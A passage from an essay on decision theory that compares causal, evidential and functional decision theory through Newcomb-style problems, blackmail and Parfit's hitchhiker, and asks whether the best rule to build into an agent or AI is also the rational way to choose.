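| 1,000 designers who built cooperators | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 designers who built defectors | 1.4 | 0.3 |

In the column of actual averages, the cooperators' designers did almost twice as well. Across each row, defection is better, by 1.9 points for one group and 1.1 for the other. A randomised trial that assigned one designer's rule would confirm the comparison across the rows, but it wouldn't establish that a designer choosing her own rule should use that comparison.

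Measuring the effect of installing a rule therefore moves the disagreement from the agents to their designers, who are now in a prisoner's dilemma themselves. If one regulator could set both players' rules, making them cooperate would come out best on both calculations. But two regulators in different countries could have the same problem as the two designers if they also tended to think alike.

A predictor can create a similar problem for a single designer. Suppose it studies the designer, but never the agent, before she chooses a rule. It predicts with 90% accuracy which rule she will install, and fills the opaque box if it expects a one-boxing rule. If she conditions on her choice, a one-boxing rule is worth $900,000 and a two-boxing rule $101,000. If she treats her choice as an intervention, the two-boxing rule is worth $1,000 more, because the box is already full or empty when she chooses.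 An FDT designer would install a one-boxing rule if the predictor modelled her reasoning, and a two-boxing rule if it relied only on where she went to university.

Because the prizes are so far apart, a small change in the assumptions can remove the disagreement. A designer who intervenes will also install a one-boxing rule if there is more than a 1 in 800 chance that the predictor examines the finished agent too and bases its forecast on what it finds, again with 90% accuracy.

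### Hedging across theories

When the theories still disagree, a designer who is unsure which one is right could weigh them against each other. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that an altruistic agent should hedge between the theories when far more is at stake under one than under the other, and should therefore act on EDT even if she thinks CDT is significantly more likely to be right.

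A simple way to hedge is to multiply each theory's advantage for an act by the probability that the theory is correct. In Newcomb's problem, EDT favours one-boxing by $979,000 and CDT favours two-boxing by $1,000. If c is the agent's confidence in CDT, she should take one box when

(1 − c) × $979,000 > c × $1,000,

which holds for any c below about 0.999. The two designers of players for the twin dilemma can't settle the matter so easily. Conditioning favours cooperation by 1.3 points. If the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, intervening favours defection by 1.5. A designer who hedges between them should build a cooperator only if she is more than about 54% confident in EDT.

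Altruism matters because an agent's choice can be evidence about what many others will do. Suppose the opaque box holds $1,100 or nothing, the transparent box holds $1,000, and the predictor is perfect. EDT favours one-boxing by $100 and CDT favours two-boxing by $1,000, so an agent that gives the theories equal weight takes both boxes. Now suppose 100 agents who all think alike each face these boxes, and each cares equally about everyone's winnings. According to EDT, one-boxing is $10,000 better, because one agent's choice to one-box is evidence that all 100 will. According to CDT, two-boxing is still $1,000 better, because each agent affects only her own winnings. She should therefore take one box unless she is more than about 91% confident in CDT.

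These calculations treat a dollar of EDT's advantage as equal to a dollar of CDT's. One reason to do so is that both theories assign the same value to each outcome and differ only in the probabilities they use. But dividing all of EDT's values by 1,000 would leave its recommendations unchanged while shrinking its advantage in Newcomb's problem to 979, and an agent that gave the theories equal weight would then take both boxes. Another method is to give each theory the same total influence over every decision. With only two options, the agent then follows the theory it thinks more likely, whatever the size of the prizes. A designer who wants to hedge has to choose among these methods, and a supporter of CDT will not accept one under which EDT's recommendation almost always prevails.

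In XOR blackmail, once the letter has arrived, EDT favours paying by $999,000 and CDT favours refusing by $1,000. An agent that weights these dollar stakes by its confidence in each theory will pay unless it is more than 99.9% confident in CDT, even though that policy costs more on average than refusing. One critic of the wager argues that EDT deserves no confidence at all because its answer here is so clearly wrong. A reader objects that this standard would rule out every theory, since someone can construct a problem in which any given theory fails. The critic accepts that the test should cover only fair problems, but *On Functional Decision Theory* objects that the theories differ on which problems are fair.

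A designer who chooses the agent's response before any letter arrives doesn't need to hedge in this case, because the two theories agree at that stage. If she instead gives the agent her own uncertainty and lets it hedge after each observation, the agent will pay.

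## Whether the best rule to build is the rational way to choose

A designer can decide in advance how an agent should respond to the termite letter without deciding what would be rational for a homeowner who has just opened it. But philosophers usually want decision theory to settle what is rational for the homeowner. Suppose the designer has shown that one-boxing agents are the best to build, because a predictor will examine the agent after she installs its rule. Does it follow that one-boxing is rational for the agent when it later faces the boxes?

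The argument that it is has three steps:

1. The best rule for the agent to have selects one-boxing.
2. If a rule is the best one for an agent to have, the acts it selects are rational when the agent performs them.
3. Therefore one-boxing is rational for the agent standing before the boxes.

Both sides can accept the first step if the forecast depends on the rule. They disagree about the second step, that an act gets its rationality from the rule that produces it (the inheritance premise).

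### Rewards for irrational acts

Allan Gibbard and William Harper, whose 1978 paper helped found CDT, held that Newcomb's predictor rewards an irrational choice. Greene points out that this could mean either that the predictor rewards irrationality itself or that it rewards one-boxing, which happens to be irrational. He reads Gibbard and Harper as making only the second claim. He thinks the first is false, because the predictor checks only whether the agent will take one box.

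The predictor rewards a particular act, so followers of any theory that recommends that act can win the million. If the predictor instead rewarded irrationality itself, followers of the correct theory could never win, and failing to win would not count against CDT. Greene concludes that people who judge rationality by the effects of single acts should admit that rational agents do worse in this case and stop blaming the predictor.

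Many philosophers readily admit that people are sometimes better off irrational, and *On Functional Decision Theory* calls this standard lore. Derek Parfit gives an example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short while, and he tells the robber that he loves his children, so please kill them. Threats no longer work on him, and the robber can only flee. Parfit thinks the man was rational to take the drug but still acts irrationally under its influence. If so, the inheritance premise is false.

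A defender of the premise can reply that the drug makes the robber leave only by showing him that threats won't open the safe. A sober man who could calmly convince him of this would be just as safe, and a supporter of FDT would call his refusal to open the safe rational. The drugged man's ravings are side effects that a better disposition wouldn't have. So the example counts against the premise only if refusing would be irrational for the sober man too, which is what the two sides dispute.

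Suppose a billionaire pays $1,000,000 to anyone who sincerely believes that the moon is hollow, and a pill produces the belief. Taking the pill may be sensible, but it doesn't make the belief better supported. In the same way, a disposition to take one box could be worth having even if taking one box is a mistake. Supporters of the premise can reply that beliefs should fit the evidence whether or not they pay, while the purpose of an instrumentally rational act is to serve the agent's goals. Two-boxers agree, but say that once the contents of the boxes are fixed, taking both serves those goals better.

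### Judging theories by their results

The philosopher David Gauthier defended the inheritance premise in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). According to Greene, Gauthier held that a disposition to choose in a certain way is rational if and only if an agent with that disposition can expect to do at least as well as with any other. He also held that if it was rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it later.

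Greene supports this kind of view by arguing that decision theorists work like engineers when they invent theories and like scientists when they test them. He therefore thinks they should judge a theory by how its followers fare. Most decision theorists derive a theory from axioms about rational preference, but Greene would first find out which theories succeed and then look for the principles behind their success.

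He follows the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people in separate rooms to name heads or tails, with a prize for both if they matched. Standard game theory gives no reason to favour either answer, so people who follow it pick at random and win half the time. Most people say "heads". If 80% do, two strangers match 68% of the time. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find for such games is rational, however they justify it.

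This example shows that a successful rule can come before a theory that explains it. It gives less support to the inheritance premise, because if most other people say "heads", saying "heads" is also the best single act according to both CDT and EDT. Newcomb's problem is harder because the best rule selects an act that causes a loss of $1,000.

Greene's other argument applies to that case. Weakness, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep people from their goals, but he finds it odd to count rationality as another handicap. He thinks that if everyone had the same abilities and luck, and only accurate beliefs, those who tend to do best should be the most rational. A two-boxer can answer that her reasoning at the boxes gained her $1,000, and that she is poor because of what the predictor found in her beforehand. But the predictor found the same way of reasoning that she is defending, so her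 answer doesn't make it less odd for rationality to be a handicap.

Greene recognises that experiments can't decide whether the rational act is the one with the best effects or the one that the theory with the best effects recommends.

### An agent that can slip away

The Parfit's hitchhiker case tests the inheritance premise on an agent that can break its word without being caught. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 when they arrive, and her predictions about people are right 99% of the time. In town, he goes into a bank to get the money. The bank has a back door, and he will never see the driver again.

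Suppose he values his life at $1,000,000. A traveller who would pay can expect

0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $989,010,

and one who would slip away can expect

0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

It is plainly better to be someone who pays. But once he is inside the bank, leaving by the back door saves him $1,000, so CDT and EDT both recommend leaving that way. The inheritance premise implies instead that he should pay.

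The obvious objection is that the best disposition would be to seem honest and then slip away without paying, but that depends on how likely the driver is to notice. For simplicity, suppose she always recognises an honest traveller and detects a secret plan to use the back door with probability d. The honest traveller gets $999,000 and the schemer expects (1 − d) × $1,000,000, so scheming is better only if d is below 0.001.

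If the driver has almost no chance of detecting the plan, the best disposition includes it, so slipping away is rational under the inheritance premise. The premise doesn't require anyone to give up a gain that nobody could have foreseen. If d is 5%, scheming is worth only $950,000, so the best disposition is to pay. Under the premise, it is then rational for the traveller to pay even though the driver has already made up her mind. He gives up a gain that would have been risky to plan for but that he could now take safely.

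A reader of *On Functional Decision Theory* suggests that an agent in such cases benefits from being *thought* irrational, so a clever agent would pretend to be a one-boxer and then take both boxes. Schwarz agrees that the reputation helps, but says the agent would also have been better off if it had really been irrational all along. If the predictor sees through pretence, the agent can get the million only by really being irrational.

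Gauthier later weakened his claim. Greene reports that by 1993 Gauthier held that it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves the agent better off than never having adopted it. By this test, the traveller should still pay, because without his commitment he would probably have died in the desert.

Gauthier's later view gives a different answer about threats. In Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail case, nine out of 10,000 refusers receive a demand by mistake. Refusing costs each of them $1,000,000, whereas someone who had never resolved to refuse would have lost only $1,000. Under this view, all nine should therefore pay. But a blackmailer who foresees this can profitably send demands to everyone, which raises the average loss from $900 to $1,000. Greene therefore objects that the later view works for promises but fails for threats.

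The philosopher Edward McClennen applied the premise only to resolutions that agents have actually made. His "resolute chooser" pays the driver who rescued him if he resolved in the desert to do so. Greene objects that an agent who first hears of the predictor when the boxes are already in front of it has made no resolution, so it takes both boxes.

### What to do, what to become, what to build

Schwarz tests FDT on someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The victim is certain that nothing similar will ever happen again, so refusing would send no signal to anyone. FDT recommends refusing because blackmailers tend to leave people who refuse alone. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant, since the victim has already received the demand and can't change that. He accepts that an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its whole life should consider how the agent's rule affects which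 demands it receives, but he doesn't think this determines what the victim should do. He also admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, uses chess to distinguish a standard of success from a procedure for meeting it. Players win by checkmate, but they do better if they also follow rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. CDT could similarly be the standard for a right choice without being a good procedure to follow. He suggests using CDT to judge acts, rules and characters separately. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for instance because others can recognize cooperators. Cooperating is then still irrational, even though it comes from a rational disposition.

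The comparison with chess is only partly apt. Rules of thumb help chess players because nobody can calculate every line, so a player who sees a forced checkmate should break any rule that advises against it. An agent would benefit from a one-boxing procedure even with unlimited computing power, because the predictor responds to the procedure itself.

MacAskill thinks FDT's supporters are usually asking which procedure is best, so their theory isn't competing with CDT and EDT as a standard for judging acts. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, present FDT as a theory of rational choice. They say it would be strange if the correct theory were one that parents would want to hide from their daughter for her own good. MacAskill replies that the theory he would want for a daughter depends on what he knows. If she might carry a gene for cancer, as in the smoking lesion, he would hope she follows EDT,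 but if he knew she didn't carry it, he would hope she follows CDT. His reason for preferring EDT treats her theory as evidence about her genes. A parent who could choose her theory would have no such reason to pick EDT, because the choice wouldn't affect her genes.

Demski replied to MacAskill that anyone who poses a decision problem should say how agents come to face it. We can then score agents on the whole process, which in the blackmail case includes the blackmailer's choice of victim. This requirement is sensible when a designer is testing agents. But the victim can know exactly how she came to receive the demand and still think that the blackmailer's choice has already been made.

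The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano goes furthest in treating the dispute as one about words. In an interview published as *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, he says that people are uncertain whether to reason causally or evidentially, but that their disagreement about updateless choice is largely semantic. He thinks causal decision theorists wouldn't recommend building an AI that follows their theory, because the results would be bad. He thinks most of them would even agree that they should stop doing what they consider right, if they could. In his view, the remaining disagreement is about which questions are interesting and how to use words like "right".

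The agreement Christiano describes holds only for forecasts the builder can still influence. He also mentions one disagreement about facts. At the cash machine in the hitchhiker case, he would consider whether he exists only in the driver's imagination as she decides whether to stop. If he thought this more than about 0.1% likely, he should pay even under CDT, given the payoffs above.

For everyday decisions, Christiano suggests that people also consider what would have happened if others had expected their decision. For example, someone tempted to reveal a secret should remember that nobody would have told her the secret if they had expected her to reveal it. A causal decision theorist can adopt this as a good habit without accepting that every act it leads to is right.

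Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, also separates the question of what to program into an AI from what is ideally rational. A designer can dismiss a problem because her AI will never meet it, but someone who proposes an ideal theory can't, so Bomb counts as a test of the theory even if the situation never occurs.

Even if which rule to build and which choice is rational are separate questions, the agent at the boxes must still choose. CDT and FDT recommend opposite choices at that moment, and calling one "right" and the other "worth following" doesn't tell the agent which to make. Supporters of FDT can add that good reasoning is the same for brains and computers, just as arithmetic is the same for people and calculators. The semantic view therefore ends the dispute only for people who use updateless theories solely to decide what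 to build.

### Whether there is a fact to find

Two attractive principles conflict when the agent can see the million. MacAskill's principle is that an agent certain of what each option would bring should take the best one, which here means taking both boxes. The other principle is that the correct theory should be self-recommending. CDT and EDT agents that foresee taking both boxes would change their rule before the forecast, so neither theory is self-recommending in this case.

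Defenders of CDT usually give up the second principle. They point out that utilitarians can accept that people might do more good if they didn't try to follow utilitarianism. Few philosophers think this alone shows that utilitarianism is false. Supporters of FDT give up the first principle instead, since an agent that always obeys it does worse overall.

Anti-realists deny that there is a fact about which principle to give up. In their view, "Which theory does better?" isn't a definite question until someone specifies what changes and when. For Newcomb's problem, it could mean any of these:

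| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| If something overrode the agent's program after the forecast, which act would make it richer? | Taking both boxes |
| Among agents that nobody interferes with, which act goes with higher winnings? | Taking one box |
| If a programmer rewrote the agent before the forecast, which rule would earn more? | A one-boxing rule |

Both sides can work out all three answers. An anti-realist thinks there is nothing more to discover, just as computer scientists don't ask which of their equivalent models of computation is the true one. Our ordinary sense of what an agent "could have done" is also unreliable here, because the choice in the story is meant to be open even though a predictor already knows it.

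A realist can answer that an agent still has to act, and needs a reason to be guided by one of these questions rather than another. The principles may conflict only because one of them is false. Before modern chemistry, metalworkers and brewers classified materials in different ways that suited their trades, and they might have concluded that no classification was best. A better account of choice could still replace CDT, EDT and FDT, as chemistry replaced those systems.

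The comparison with chemistry is optimistic, because chemists could test their theories in the laboratory, whereas followers of all three decision theories can expect the same winnings from every experiment. Anti-realists can offer voting as a closer parallel. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of ranking three or more candidates from voters' rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, and few people conclude that one method must still be the true one. But conflicting principles don't prove anti-realism. Neither does Oesterheld's argument that every measure presupposes a theory, since there could be a fact about which theory is right that no neutral measure can reveal.

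### A designer who cares only about results

Suppose a designer wants her agent to earn as much as possible and has no interest in whether its acts are rational. If the predictor will examine the agent after she installs its rule, all these positions lead to the same choice:

| Position | Is one-boxing rational after the forecast? | Rule to install before it |
|---|---|---|
| CDT as the standard for acts and rules alike (MacAskill) | No | One-boxing |
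| Acts inherit rationality from the best disposition or theory (Gauthier in 1986, Greene) | Yes | One-boxing |
| The dispute is largely about words (Christiano) | It depends on what "rational" means | One-boxing |
| Anti-realism | There is no answer until someone fixes the question | One-boxing |

The designer may still have to consider what the agent thinks is rational. Suppose it has a one-boxing rule but can override the rule when it becomes convinced that an act is irrational. If one copy in 100 overrides the rule and takes both boxes, and a perfect predictor foresees which copies will do so, the average loss is 0.01 × $999,000 = $9,990 per copy. If the predictor never foresees it, the average gain is only $10. A designer who accepts MacAskill's position should therefore avoid building an agent that shares her view that taking both boxes is rational and can act on that view.

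The designer could instead give a CDT agent different goals, so that it has no reason to override anything. Schwarz suggests a desire for revenge as a defence against blackmail. If paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, a CDT agent will refuse as long as it values exposing the blackmailer at more than $999,000. Its refusal is then rational by CDT's standard. But the agent will also value revenge in situations where the designer would rather have the money, and Schwarz notes that it will still take both of Newcomb's boxes.

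MacAskill expects the best procedure for an AI to be far messier than CDT, EDT or FDT, because it depends on the AI's computing resources and on particular facts about the world. He points out that nobody calculates expected utility over every possible act and state, and he is happy to use rough rules himself. A designer who cares only about results can accept a mixture of such rules that follows no single theory. She needs evidence that the mixture works in the situations her agent will face, but she doesn't have to defend it as an account of rational choice.

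The designer can't set the philosophical question aside when somebody has already predicted her own choice of rule and then filled or emptied the box, because the best rule can then depend on whether she evaluates rules by conditioning or by intervening. According to the inheritance premise, she should choose as the best kind of designer would have chosen, but according to CDT, she should treat the box's contents as fixed. She wants the most money whichever view she follows, so she can't use that goal to decide between them.
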